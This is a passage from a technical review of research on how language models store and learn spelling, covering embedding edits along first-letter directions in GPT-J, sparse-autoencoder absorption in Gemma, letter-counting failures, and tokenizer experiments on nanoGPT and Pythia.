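| 5 | not reported | 99.5% |

Projection hardly affected GPT-J, which still got about 94.5% of first letters right. Projection leaves only the negative bias in the yes-or-no probe for the token's first letter, so that probe always outputs "no". GPT-J therefore can't be using the probe's cut-off. The closest-direction rule is less sensitive to projection because, for most tokens, the correct letter was the only one with a positive cosine. Projection reduces that cosine to zero, which is still the highest of the 26.

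In half of GPT-J's errors after projection, it named the token's second letter. MW and JB took this as a promising sign, but more than half of the 5.5% may be tokens that GPT-J would have got wrong without the projection.

Reflection gives much better evidence. With this edit, GPT-J got 265 of 1,052 tokens wrong, and in 91% of these errors it output another letter from the same token. For a seven-letter token with no repeated letters, random errors would do this about 24% of the time, since six of the 25 possible wrong letters are in the token. The edit seems to weaken information about the first letter while leaving information about the others, so the model outputs one of those instead.

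MW and JB made larger edits by raising k in steps up to 29. For nearly all tokens, the model's answer eventually switched to a wrong letter, often at around k = 5. It switched to E at k = 5 for " Neg", to D at k = 11 for " administration" and to R at k = 17 for " car". The first wrong answer was the token's second letter in 41.7% of cases, its third in 24.3% and its fourth in 10.7%. It was a letter not in the token in only 13.7%.

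The closest-direction rule failed at an average k of 1.1, while GPT-J withstood edits about four times as strong. MW and JB conclude that GPT-J uses these directions but must also have other ways to identify the first letter.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the probe's direction only roughly matches the one GPT-J uses. Suppose the cosine between the two is 0.5, and nothing else in the embedding affects the probe's total. Projection then removes only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) of what GPT-J uses, and k has to reach 4 to remove all of it. Such a mismatch is plausible because the probes may have overfitted, but it doesn't explain " contact" well, since GPT-J still answered C at k = 29. The cosine would have to be below 0.19 to account for that, and directions that far off probably would not have worked as well as they did in the next experiment.

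### Adding another letter's direction

To insert a letter, MW and JB added a small multiple of its direction to the embedding:

new embedding = e + c × w(new letter).

MW and JB tried three random letters on each of 100 tokens. With c = 0.005, GPT-J named the inserted letter in about 94% of the 300 trials. In all 18 failures it named the original letter, and 16 of the failures involved Q, X, Y or Z. These letters have the shortest weight vectors, so the same c produces a smaller change. When they rescaled the vectors to a common length of about 121, the success rate rose to 98%.

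This is the best evidence that the directions have a causal role in GPT-J's answers. When the researchers added a letter's direction, the model named that letter out of 25 wrong ones, rather than just becoming less accurate. The result also suggests that the probes' directions are not mainly the product of overfitting, because a direction that only fitted peculiarities of the training tokens would be unlikely to produce that letter.

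However, the edit is large. The added vector has a length of about 0.6, while a typical embedding is about 1.0 from the average of all embeddings, and unedited embeddings point only very slightly towards their first letter's direction. When the added vector was half as long, GPT-J almost never named the new letter. The experiment shows that later layers respond to these directions when the signal is strong, but it doesn't show how much they rely on the weak signal in an ordinary embedding.

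### Whether the token keeps its meaning

To check whether edits this large ruin the embedding, MW and JB had GPT-J continue the prompt "A typical definition of" followed by the edited token. They tested 189 whole English words for which GPT-J, after the edit, had given the second letter when asked for the first.

In almost all cases, the definition survived edits well beyond the point where the first-letter answer changed. For " hatred", GPT-J stopped answering H at k = 2, but still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility up to k = 10. At k = 20 the definition became circular ("a feeling of hatred"), and at k = 40 it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group". So a range of edits changes the first-letter answer but leaves the meaning intact, as one would expect if the embedding encodes the two separately. MW and JB judged the definitions by reading them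 and gave no overall score. They also picked words for which the letter edit had worked cleanly, so the result may be less clean for other tokens.

Inserting a letter can also distort the model's definition of a word. At c = 0.005, many definitions stayed the same, but some changed. With a V added, GPT-J defined "artisan" as a person who lives in a rural area and works in the fields. At twice that strength, GPT-J almost always named the new letter, but its definitions often had nothing to do with the word. It defined " Bare" as "to make a hole in the ground".

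These odd definitions have little to do with letters. MW and JB found that pushing an embedding far enough in any random direction produces the same few themes, such as membership of a group, small round objects and holes. The themes seem to depend on the distance from the average embedding.

They report the effect of random directions only on the definitions, not on the first-letter answers. This hardly matters for the inserted letters, since a random push is very unlikely to produce one intended letter 98% of the time, and the other 25 directions already serve as a comparison. It matters more for the removal experiments, because a random push might also make GPT-J get some first letters wrong, and perhaps answer with the second letter instead. Repeating the removals with random vectors of the same length would show how many of the errors are due to the first-letter direction itself.

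### First-letter features in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues ran causal tests on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an activation that sets how much of its direction to include. Training penalises the total activation, so the network learns to use few latents for each hidden state.

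In layer 3, one latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on " short". A second latent, specific to the word "short", was active on that token instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But the second latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction to the hidden state.

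The researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After they removed the part of the "short" latent that lies along the probe's direction, zeroing the rest had no significant effect. For this token, the probe had found the component that the model uses to name the first letter. This result is cleaner than GPT-J's because the edit only removed something that was naturally present.

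Chanin and colleagues call this behaviour of the "short" latent "feature absorption" and trace it to the training penalty. Suppose the hidden state for " short" is s + h, where s represents "starts with S" and h represents everything specific to the word. The autoencoder can use one latent for s and another for h, with a total activation of 2, or a single latent for s + h, with an activation of 1. Both reproduce the hidden state exactly, but the single latent has the lower penalty. The general "starts with S" latent would then be inactive on " short", so switching it off would have no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the S direction for that word.

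They also swapped letters by switching off the latent for the true first letter and setting the latent for a random new letter to its usual activation. With the best autoencoders, in layers 7 to 9, this often replaced the model's answer with the new letter. The averages cover a wide range, from tokens that switched completely to tokens that didn't change at all. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because a word-specific latent would still supply the original letter.

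These edits to hidden states, like the patching results for the same model, don't show whether the letter came from the embedding or an early layer.

First-letter tasks have since become a standard test for sparse autoencoders, but they no longer test whether the model uses the spelling that the probe finds. *SAEBench* stopped switching off latents because this works only in early and middle layers, before attention has moved the letter to the answer position. Instead, it measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scores its own design the same way. Both methods rely on the probe's direction being the right one, so a good score is not further evidence that the model uses it.

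### Edits that change the sound

Two later studies edited embeddings along directions for sound. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe to predict which speech sounds a word contains from its embedding in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They then asked the model for rhymes after subtracting the direction for the word's vowel and adding the direction for another one:

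new embedding = e + c × (w(new vowel) − w(old vowel)).

As c increased, the model's answers tended to shift from rhymes with the old vowel to words with the new one. The paper illustrates this with "leet" but gives no success rate.

The other study, *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026), has better controls. It examines the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word's first sound. Kim and Lee trained a linear probe on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It correctly classified 41 of 41 exceptions in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model. A probe that relied only on the first letter would have got all of them wrong.

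Kim and Lee then made 500 artificial embeddings with the same overall statistics as real ones, removed the sound direction from each and added back a chosen amount of it. In a translation prompt, the models preferred "a" when this amount matched the average for words that start with a consonant sound, and "an" when it matched the average for words that start with a vowel sound. The edits stayed close to the natural range, and the models could not have memorised anything about these embeddings because they didn't belong to real words.

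After Kim and Lee removed the sound direction, neither a new linear probe nor an MLP did better than chance, so they conclude that the embeddings hold this property in a single direction. The same check would be useful for GPT-J, which still got 94.5% of first letters right after projection. If new probes could still find the first letter, that would explain the result.

Both studies support the general idea that models use the information about a word's form that its embedding contains. They also raise the possibility that GPT-J's first-letter directions partly encode sound, and that the model works out the letter from the sound. Testing the edits on words with silent first letters would be as useful as testing the probes on them.

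### Spelling a word and answering questions about it

The edits to GPT-J concern a question it can answer well, but it failed when asked whether a token contains a given letter, answering "Y" to nearly everything. Yet it could often spell the same token, or at least produce a misspelling that included the letter. Asking for an unordered list of the letters also usually gave the right answer. Linear probes can detect letter presence in GPT-J's embeddings, so the model clearly fails to use recoverable information for this particular task.

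MW and JB suspect that the difference arises because a yes-or-no answer has to come from a single pass through the network, while a spelling takes one pass per letter. They draw on an earlier post about GPT-3, *The “spelling miracle”*, which describes spelling as a chain of predictions. At each step the model assigns probabilities to up to 27 options, the 26 letters and an end marker, and the letter it writes becomes part of the input for the next step. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 spelled about 85% of the tested tokens correctly. For a six-letter token, that corresponds to about 97% accuracy per letter if each step is equally reliable.

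The letters already written strongly influence the ones that follow. In one experiment, a prompt for the spelling of " Nixon" included the start of an answer, "I-R-E-P-R-E-S-E-N-T-". GPT-3 continued letter by letter with a rambling sentence that mentioned power and the end of the world, and never returned to the name. Spelling therefore combines information about the token with ordinary next-token prediction, and a model can spell a token correctly without having all its letters available at once.

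But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J names first letters in a single pass. To answer the letter-presence question, the model must also identify which of the 26 letters to look for, check the token for it, and turn the result into a yes or no. GPT-J may fail at any of these stages.

The *CUTE* benchmark (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested instruction-tuned models with 7 to 132 billion parameters, giving four worked examples for each task. The models spelled common words very well, but did much worse when asked whether a word contains a given letter. They did well when asked whether a sentence contains a given word, so they could handle the yes-or-no format.

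Edman and colleagues then repeated the letter tasks with random strings of consonants, such as "fxqg". Tokenizers split these strings into pieces averaging 1.6 characters, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words. The models did as well or better on the strings in every task except joining separated letters into a word. This suggests that the main obstacle is accessing the letters inside a longer token. The result also fits the account of spelling as a chain, since each letter the model writes is a separate token that it can read directly in later steps, so a model can avoid much of the problem by spelling the word before answering.

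Datta and colleagues propose instead that models fail at counting letters because they compute the right count and then suppress it in their last layers. Their probes found the correct count even when the model's answer was wrong. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, much as GPT-J kept answering "Y".

To find where the model loses the right answer, the researchers converted hidden states at different depths into next-token probabilities, as if each were the final state. They tracked the gap in probability between the model's eventual answer and the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads in the last layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, and the feed-forward network after them widened it by another 8.

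This is weak evidence of suppression, because the researchers included only examples that the model got wrong. The gap had to be positive at the end, and it was probably close to zero in the early layers, where neither number had much probability, so it would have widened somewhere even if the model had never worked out the right count. Activation patching gives more direct support, but mainly for one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B. Copying in that head's output from a run with the correct answer weakened the model's preference for that answer by around 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs.

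The probes may also have found a count that the model never computes. A linear probe can add up signs of a letter from the word's tokens even if no later layer does. One could test this by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction for "two", as in the edits on GPT-J, and checking whether the model's answer moves towards 2. Similar edits along the directions for letter presence would show whether GPT-J uses what an embedding encodes about later letters when it spells a word. MW and JB report edits only along the first-letter directions.

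## How models learn spelling without seeing letters

Any information about spelling in the embedding table, including the first-letter directions that GPT-J responds to, must come from training on sequences of tokens. Part of it could come from how the tokenizer splits words, part from links between a word's letters and its meaning or grammar, and part from web pages that spell words out. Researchers have studied tokenization, meaning and grammar by training small models on altered text. They have much less direct evidence about spelled-out text.

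### One word, many tokenizations

Kaushal and Mahowald proposed that models learn spelling because the same word can be split into different tokens. For example, "dictionary" is tokenized differently with and without a space before it. The word has five forms if we include the plural, with and without a space, and the misspelling "dicionary". These five forms use eight different tokens, and the usual form, " dictionary", shares no tokens with the other four.

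All five mean nearly the same thing, so treating them alike helps a model predict the text that follows. The model could learn each correspondence separately, but if it encoded the letters in every token, it could also recognise the word when it was split into tokens in a way that did not appear in the training data.

This only matters if the same word is often split into tokens in different ways. To estimate how often that happens, Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, for 466 frequent words, nearly all with eight or more letters. They also counted strings that differed from one of these words by one added, missing or changed character, unless the string was at least as close to another dictionary word.

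| What counts as the word | Average number of tokenizations |
|---|---|
| Exact spelling, any capitals, no space before it | 6 |
| Exact spelling, any capitals, with or without a space | 18 |
| The same, plus strings one character away | 214 |

(Their text gives 12.91 for the middle figure, but their breakdown by word length fits 17.91.) More than 90% of the tokenizations therefore come from misspellings and other variants, such as " signatre", which is split into " sign" and "atre".

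The total of over 200 tokenizations counts one that occurs once the same as one that occurs a million times. Words with roughly 9 million occurrences had only about four times as many tokenizations as words with roughly 160,000. Most of the tokenizations must be rare, and a model probably receives a common word in its usual form nearly all the time.

### Adding random cuts

If models learn spelling from seeing words split into tokens in different ways, adding more varied splits should improve probe scores. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this with continuous bag-of-words, a simple method that learns one vector per token by predicting each token from the tokens around it. They trained six sets of vectors on 1.1 billion characters of the Pile. For four of the sets, they split some words at random into two tokens from GPT-J's vocabulary. For example, "schematics" is normally sche + mat + ics, but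 could become schema + tics or schematic + s.

| Tokenizer | Words selected for a random cut | Letter presence, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | none | 60.6 |
| GPT-J | none | 63.2 |
| GPT-J | 5% | 66.0 |
| GPT-J | 10% | 65.6 |
| GPT-J | 20% | 64.2 |
| GPT-J | 50% | 62.3 |

Random vectors scored about 47. A few random cuts helped, but too many hurt, probably because the corpus was small and the extra cuts left the model with fewer examples of each token. The 2.8-point gain was modest but consistent across random seeds and data splits. The probing method was the same as in the main experiment, so if Sato and Sasano are right that the main experiment's published averages are actually the scores for one letter, these figures may have the same problem.

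Random cuts can also raise the score without teaching a model to spell. Because "schematics" can be cut into schema + tics or schematic + s, "schema" and "schematic" occur in the same contexts and end up with similar vectors. A probe trained on one can then predict the letters of the other. Keeping tokens with the same lemma on the same side of the train/test split doesn't prevent this, because the two words have different lemmas.

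Simple word vectors are also a weak stand-in for a language model. Itzhak and Levy found much less spelling information in GloVe's vectors than in the embeddings of transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) tried randomly splitting tokens when training transformers. Their method takes normally tokenized text and repeatedly replaces a randomly chosen token with two shorter tokens that spell the same string. For example, "example" can become "exam" and "ple", and a later step can split "exam" again. By default, the number of steps is a tenth of the number of tokens.

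A model with 50 million parameters was trained on randomly cut tokens, then returned to normal tokenization and fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words contains the most n's or ends in "ad". It quickly reached near-perfect accuracy. An otherwise identical model trained without random cuts did not reach high accuracy, and an older method that randomly skips merge rules helped less. The benefit also appeared in a model with 275 million parameters. GPT-2 improved after 7,000 further training steps with random cuts, while the same number of steps with normal tokenization had no effect.

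Sims and colleagues also compared the hidden states that different cuts of the same word produced. These states moved closer together with each layer in the model trained on random cuts, but not in the normally trained model. This is the kind of mapping between tokenizations that Kaushal and Mahowald had in mind.

However, the normally trained model had also learned from web text with capitals, missing spaces and misspellings, and it still did not do well on the questions. So cutting words into tokens in varied ways can teach a transformer about letters, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the variety in ordinary text teaches a small model much about them. The experiment also tested answers rather than embeddings, and a model can fail to use spelling information that a probe can recover.

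*The “spelling miracle”* raises the more general objection that the proposal explains why knowing the spelling would help a model predict text, but not how training produces that knowledge. Sato and Sasano's experiments come closer to explaining how.

### Training on altered text

Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT, a model with the same number of layers and embedding size as the smallest GPT-2, on about 13 billion tokens of web text. They then retrained it from scratch on altered versions of the text. They used their length-matched letter-presence test, on which guessing scores 50%, to compare how well a probe could detect letters in the embeddings.

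One alteration replaced each string with a fixed random one. For example, "she dreams she is dreaming" becomes "wij gkaswd wij da qwmmfans". "She" becomes "wij" both times, but "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer look related. The other replaced each letter with a new random one at every occurrence, so the first "she" becomes "xwe" and the second "dmj". The researchers trained models on each version with BPE and with whole words as tokens.

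| Tokens | Ordinary text | Fixed random strings | Scrambled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Whole words | 61.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The whole-word model was bound to score 50% with fixed random strings, because it received essentially the same sequence of numbers as before. Only the strings attached to those numbers had changed. This result is a useful check that the probe doesn't find letters where there are none.

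Fixed random strings lowered accuracy by 12.9 percentage points with BPE and 11.2 with whole words (the paper writes these as percentages). Sato and Sasano conclude that associations between a word's form and its meaning play a strong role. But random strings remove grammatical endings, the resemblance between related words, and the usual letter sequences of English as well as these associations, so the drop measures the combined effect of losing them all.

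Accuracy for scrambled text was 58.2%. Sato and Sasano had expected about 50%, because scrambled text has no meaning, grammar or English spelling from which a model could learn letters. With whole-word tokens, accuracy fell to 50.0%, so the remaining information about letters must come from BPE.

Scrambled text scored higher than text with fixed random strings, even though sentences in the latter still make sense. The paper doesn't explain why, but token length is a likely reason. Long strings seldom recur in random letters, so BPE builds mostly short tokens from scrambled text, and probes detect letters more easily in short tokens. For the same reason, subtracting 58.2% from 66.7% doesn't show how much ordinary models learn from sources other than BPE.

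### The trace that merge rules leave

BPE applies its merge rules in order of rank, so the letters in a word determine where the tokenizer cuts it. Sato and Sasano illustrate this with the string " abcd", whose leading space the tokenizer marks as Ġ. If no rule joins the whole string, the cut depends on whether b + c ranks above or below c + d.

| Step | If b + c ranks higher | If c + d ranks higher |
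|---|---|---|
| Start | Ġ·a·b·c·d | Ġ·a·b·c·d |
| Join Ġ + a | Ġa·b·c·d | Ġa·b·c·d |
| Join the higher-ranked pair | Ġa·bc·d | Ġa·b·cd |
| Apply the next rule that fits | Ġa·bcd | Ġab·cd |

If the merge rule b + c ranks high, the tokenizer usually joins a b to the c after it, so a token ending in b is rarely followed by one starting with c. This pattern holds for all tokens ending in b, whatever their other letters, and it helps a model predict the next token. Training can therefore give these tokens' embeddings something in common, which a probe can detect. Sato and Sasano checked part of this account in the scrambled text and found that the lower a pair's merge rule ranked, the more often a token boundary separated the two letters.

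To isolate the effect, they built a tokenizer whose vocabulary contains every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space. That makes

2 × (26 + 26² + 26³) = 36,556 tokens.

The tokenizer's rules first join the space to the first letter of a word, then join pairs of letters, and then build longer tokens. The rules within each stage are in random order. A model trained on scrambled text with this tokenizer scored 62.4%. Sato and Sasano then replaced each token in the tokenized text with a random one of the same length, keeping any leading space. This removed any connection between a token's letters and the tokens around it, and accuracy fell to 50.1%. In this experiment, merge rules therefore account for everything the model learned about letters.

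They also split the results by the position of the letter in the token.

| Token | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins a word | 49.8% | 54.4% | 90.6% |
| Later in a word | 73.8% | 61.2% | 72.5% |

The paper describes accuracy as "high" for the first and second letters of tokens with a leading space, but the figures are 49.8%, which is chance, and 54.4%, which is barely better. This looks like a slip, because the derivation meant to explain the high accuracy is about the opening letters of a token without a leading space.

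The figures fit the theory well. This tokenizer always joins the space to the first letter of a word, whichever letter it is, so that letter never influences a cut and the embedding should not encode it. The last letter of a word-initial token is next to a possible cut, where the rank of the pair it forms with the following letter matters, and it scores 90.6%. In tokens from later in a word, the two outer letters are also easier to detect than the middle one.

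The mechanism works only where the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, because GPT-2's tokenizer and others like it don't merge across the space between two words. The boundary between " dictionary" and " of", for example, would be there whatever letters " dictionary" ended in. A model can therefore learn very little in this way about the letters of a word that nearly always appears as a single token.

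### Which letters can follow which

English spelling also restricts what can come next within a word. If a tokenizer splits words into three-letter pieces, " request" becomes " req" + "ues" + "t", " acquire" becomes " acq" + "uir" + "e", and " sequence" becomes " seq" + "uen" + "ce". Nearly every token that follows " req", " acq" or " seq" begins with "u". A model can predict these "u" tokens better if it groups them together, and a probe can then detect the grouping.

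Sato and Sasano tested this with a tokenizer that splits every word into three-character pieces regardless of which letters they contain, so merge rules have no influence. They used it to train nanoGPT on ordinary text. The probe scored 80.3% on tokens from later in a word and 50.1% on tokens that begin a word. Sato and Sasano attribute the 30-point gap to spelling constraints, since only later tokens follow another piece of the same word.

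The 80.3% result is good evidence that a model can learn letters from neighbouring pieces of a word, though varied tokenization may also have contributed. This tokenizer often divides the same letters in different ways. For example, it cuts "dislike" into dis + lik + e but "unlike" into unl + ike.

The 50.1% is harder to accept. In the whole-word model every token begins a word, and that model scored 61.2% without help from merge rules or neighbouring pieces. The three-letter tokenizer also keeps short words such as " the" and " cat" whole, so their meaning and grammar should reveal at least a few letters. The restriction between " req" and the next token also applies equally in both directions, so it ought to affect the embedding of " req" too. Possibly the same probe was trained on word-initial and later tokens and mainly learned a pattern that holds for the later ones. The paper doesn't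 say whether the two kinds had separate probes.

The same doubt affects the estimate for merge rules. Among BPE tokens of up to three letters, word-initial tokens scored 75.3% and later ones 86.2%. Sato and Sasano attribute the 25-point difference between 75.3% and 50.1% to merge rules. But BPE also produces more meaningful pieces, so the 25 points are best treated as an upper estimate. For example, a cut after three letters gives "enter", "entire" and "entry" the same first token, while BPE can keep common words and prefixes intact.

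### Meaning and word endings

Neither merge rules nor constraints between pieces can explain the 61.2%, because the tokens are whole words. Sato and Sasano examined two other sources.

Some letter combinations go with particular meanings, like the sl- of "slip", "slide" and "slope", so words that share them may end up with similar vectors. In the split that kept words with the same letter before the target letter together, accuracy fell by 3.9 points. When Sato and Sasano grouped words by the letter after it instead, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, to 57.8%. (Their text rounds both to about 3.)

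These drops are probably too large to be due to sound and meaning alone. In the probe for the letter "a", grouping by the previous letter also puts "teach" and "teacher" on the same side, so the test removes ordinary related words along with groups like "slip" and "slide". The test also changes only how the probe is trained, so the model keeps whatever it already learned from those words.

The grammar experiment changed the model's training text. One version reduced words to their dictionary forms, which removes endings such as -s and -ed. Another reduced them to stems, which also removes endings such as -ly and -ful. Accuracy was 58.2% with dictionary forms and 57.3% with stems, which is 3.0 and 3.9 percentage points below the whole-word baseline.

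That may not be the right baseline. The paper introduces these experiments as using no subword segmentation, but also describes training a BPE tokenizer on each version of the text. If the models did use BPE, the baseline should be 66.7%, and the drops would be 8.5 and 9.4 points. Removing endings also takes many words whose last letters follow from their grammar out of the vocabulary, so some of the drop may come from a harder test rather than from the model learning less about spelling.

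Image generators provide separate evidence that models infer letters from grammar. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) compared several generators that were trained on the same images and asked to draw words on signs. Some used the text encoder from T5, which receives tokens, and others used one that receives the individual bytes of the text. The T5-based generators sometimes drew "fought" as "fighted". Across 23 irregular verbs, they wrongly added -ed in 11% of images, while the generators with byte input never did. The T5-based generators had evidently combined the verb's meaning with the usual past-tense ending, which gives the right letters for most verbs.

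### Text that spells words out

A model could also learn spelling from text that states it. Web pages contain words with hyphens or spaces between the letters, names that people spell out, glossaries, and lists of words that start with a given letter. Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they couldn't rule out this source. Their ordinary web text may have contained many usable spellings, although their scrambled text contained none.

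Word lists and spelled-out words should reveal the letters of both word-initial and later tokens, but in their own results, word-initial tokens scored 50.1% with the three-letter tokenizer. If that figure is reliable, it suggests that nanoGPT learned almost nothing from spelled-out text at this scale.

Liu and colleagues coined the term "spelling miracle" for the near-perfect spelling of very large models. They list several possible sources of this ability in web text, including pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists, typos and words with a dash or space between the letters, but they didn't test any of them. *The “spelling miracle”* sketches how a small number of explicit spellings could spread to other words. A model that can spell "the" and often finds "this" shortly after it in alphabetical lists could infer that "this" probably begins with t, and perhaps with th. Rhymes in song lyrics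 could provide similar evidence about endings, though it would sometimes be misleading. A model that can spell "beat" and sees it rhymed with "complete" might infer that "complete" ends in -eat.

GPT-3's spelling mistakes are consistent with this idea. They often have the right beginning and end but the wrong middle, as when " manslaughter" became MANSTERDER. Many others sound like the original word, such as ALINE for " align". Liu and colleagues saw similar errors, such as "accomidate" for "accommodate", only in generators without access to characters. They suggest that pronunciation guides may be the source. But people also misspell words by sound, as a reader of the post pointed out, so a model could learn these errors from ordinary misspellings. It could likewise learn correct beginnings and endings from related words and grammar.

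In GPT-J, probes identified second letters almost as easily as first ones, which is evidence against alphabetical lists as the main source of spelling information. Kaushal and Mahowald also reasoned that if the model learned spelling from text such as "t h e", probes should do best on frequent tokens, because writers would have spaced those out most often. Instead, the probes did slightly better on less frequent tokens. Neither result rules out a smaller contribution from these sources.

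Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what explicit spellings teach. They fine-tuned T5 on 10,000 spelled words and tested it on other words. When they trained only the part that produces the output, the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, correctly spelled 66% of the most common words and 65% of the rarest. Training the whole model raised the score to 90% for the rarest words but only to 68% for the most common.

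The difference comes from how T5 tokenizes these words. A rare word consists of several tokens, many of which also occur in the training words, so the model can learn their spelling from those words. Among the most common 1% of words, 87% are a single token, which by definition does not appear in any other word. So the training examples taught the model to spell the tokens they contained, but very little about how to spell other tokens.

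If training on web text works the same way, spelled-out text must cover most of the vocabulary, directly or through lists and rhymes, to account for a model's spelling. Pretraining is far longer than this fine-tuning, so it could produce more general learning. To test this, a reader of *The “spelling miracle”* suggested computing how a spelling exercise changes the model's weights, then searching the training data for passages that change them in a similar way. If those passages were mostly glossaries and spelled-out words, that would be strong evidence that models learn spelling from such text.

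The latest commercial models are poor evidence of what models learn about spelling from ordinary text, because developers may have added spelling questions to the training data. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that recent models had been trained specifically on counting the r's in "strawberry". In tests from November 2025, leading models answered the original question correctly, but small variations, such as misspelling the word with an extra r, could still cause errors.

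### From small models to large ones

Sato and Sasano caution that nanoGPT is small and that larger models may rely on other cues. On the length-matched test, GPT-J's margin over chance is twice nanoGPT's. GPT-J may have learned more from the same sources or had additional ones.

Larger models train on similar text with similar tokenizers, so all the sources of spelling information that worked for nanoGPT are also available to them, though the relative importance of these sources probably changes. Many newer models have vocabularies more than twice the size of nanoGPT's and keep more words whole, which leaves fewer split words from which to learn about merge rules and neighbouring pieces. Spelled-out text is rare, so it should matter more to a model that trains on far more text and memorizes more of it.

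First letters are the clearest sign that the small-model experiments leave out some of the ways large models learn spelling. In the controlled tests, nanoGPT learned nothing about the first letter of a word from merge rules, and with the three-letter tokenizer the probe found no letters in word-initial tokens. Yet in three of the large models that Hiraoka and Inui studied, the first letter of a word-initial token was the easiest one to recover. The artificial tokenizers exaggerate the contrast, since nanoGPT scored 75.3% on short word-initial tokens with ordinary BPE. But large models probably have other ways to learn first letters. Related words usually begin alike, and alphabetical lists group words by their first letter. Abbreviations may also help, since a text that introduces the World Health Organization as the WHO shows the first letters of three words.

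## How spelling knowledge varies with model size, token frequency and training time

Larger models answer spelling questions better than smaller ones. It is less clear whether their embeddings encode more about spelling, because most comparisons between sizes also change the tokenizer, the training text or both. Researchers have reported conflicting results on whether frequent or rare tokens are easier to spell, and on whether spelling knowledge emerges early or late in training.

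### Four sizes with one tokenizer

Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, ran the cleanest test of model size. They used four models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. All Pythia models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, as GPT-J was.

A shared tokenizer matters because how the tokenizer splits words affects both what a model can learn about letters and how hard a word is to spell. If one model receives "consciously" as two tokens and another receives it as three, they need different information to spell it. The letter-presence ranking from BERT to GPT-J mixes these effects with the effect of size. GPT-2 and GPT-J use the same BPE tokens, but GPT-J was trained on different text and far more of it, so comparing those two doesn't isolate size either. The Pythia models share both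 the tokenizer and the training text.

Ciaccio and colleagues asked each model whether a string of one to six letters occurs in a word, as in "Is _dr inside drink?". An underscore before the string means it has to start the word, and one after it means it has to end the word. For every true string, they drew a false one of the same length and position at random from other words, so guessing gives an F1 of about 0.50.

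Each model was first fine-tuned on 5,264 examples from 200 words to teach it the format, then tested on about 1.2 million examples, nearly all from other words. None of the 200 words began with a, h, o or v, yet the models did almost as well on beginnings with those letters as on the rest. Models with random weights, fine-tuned in the same way, did no better than always answering "yes". The fine-tuning therefore can't have taught the models much spelling.

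Some of the questions don't require knowledge of spelling. If the tokenizer splits "consciously" into consci + ously, a model can find "ously" by matching one token with another. The researchers excluded 44,110 such examples from the table, and every model except the smallest got at least 99% of them right. In the table, "simple" words are those with no prefix or suffix.

| String | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B |
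|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| First letter of a simple word | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Single letter in the middle | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Last letter | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Prefixes | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Roots in the middle of a word | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Suffixes | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The smallest model's low scores are hard to interpret, because it also did worse at plain token matching and may not have learned the task properly. From 160 million parameters upwards, larger models improve mostly on the beginnings of words. Scores for first letters rise by 0.15 between the 160M and 1B models, while scores for last letters rise by only 0.02.

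The gap between first letters and middle letters is partly due to the questions, since "Is _d inside drink?" concerns one position, while "Is i inside drink?" requires a search through the word. Last letters are a fairer comparison, and the 1B model still scores 0.18 lower on them than on first letters. Hiraoka and Okazaki, however, found that the ends of tokens were at least as easy to probe from embeddings as the beginnings, possibly because models get better at using first letters than last ones even when the embeddings hold both.

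Models did better on longer strings. For strings in the middle of simple words, the 1B model scored 0.77 with one letter and 0.87 with six. Ciaccio and colleagues suggest that this is because longer strings carry more meaning. But the false strings are random, so a six-letter one usually contains several letters that the word lacks, and the model can reject it by detecting any one of them.

The 1B model was also better at recognising roots and suffixes than other parts of words. In words with a prefix or suffix, it scored 0.91 on four-letter roots, such as "like" in "unlikely", and 0.78 on other four-letter strings from the middle. It scored 0.90 on suffixes and 0.86 on other endings, but did no better on prefixes than on other beginnings. All four models recognised "er" better in words like "faster", where it is a suffix, than in words like "corner", where it isn't. This supports the sceptical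 view of spelling tests, since a model can detect "like" in "dislike" because the words are related in meaning. Some of the overall score of 0.83 probably comes from knowledge of meaning rather than spelling.

### Spelling whole words at larger scales

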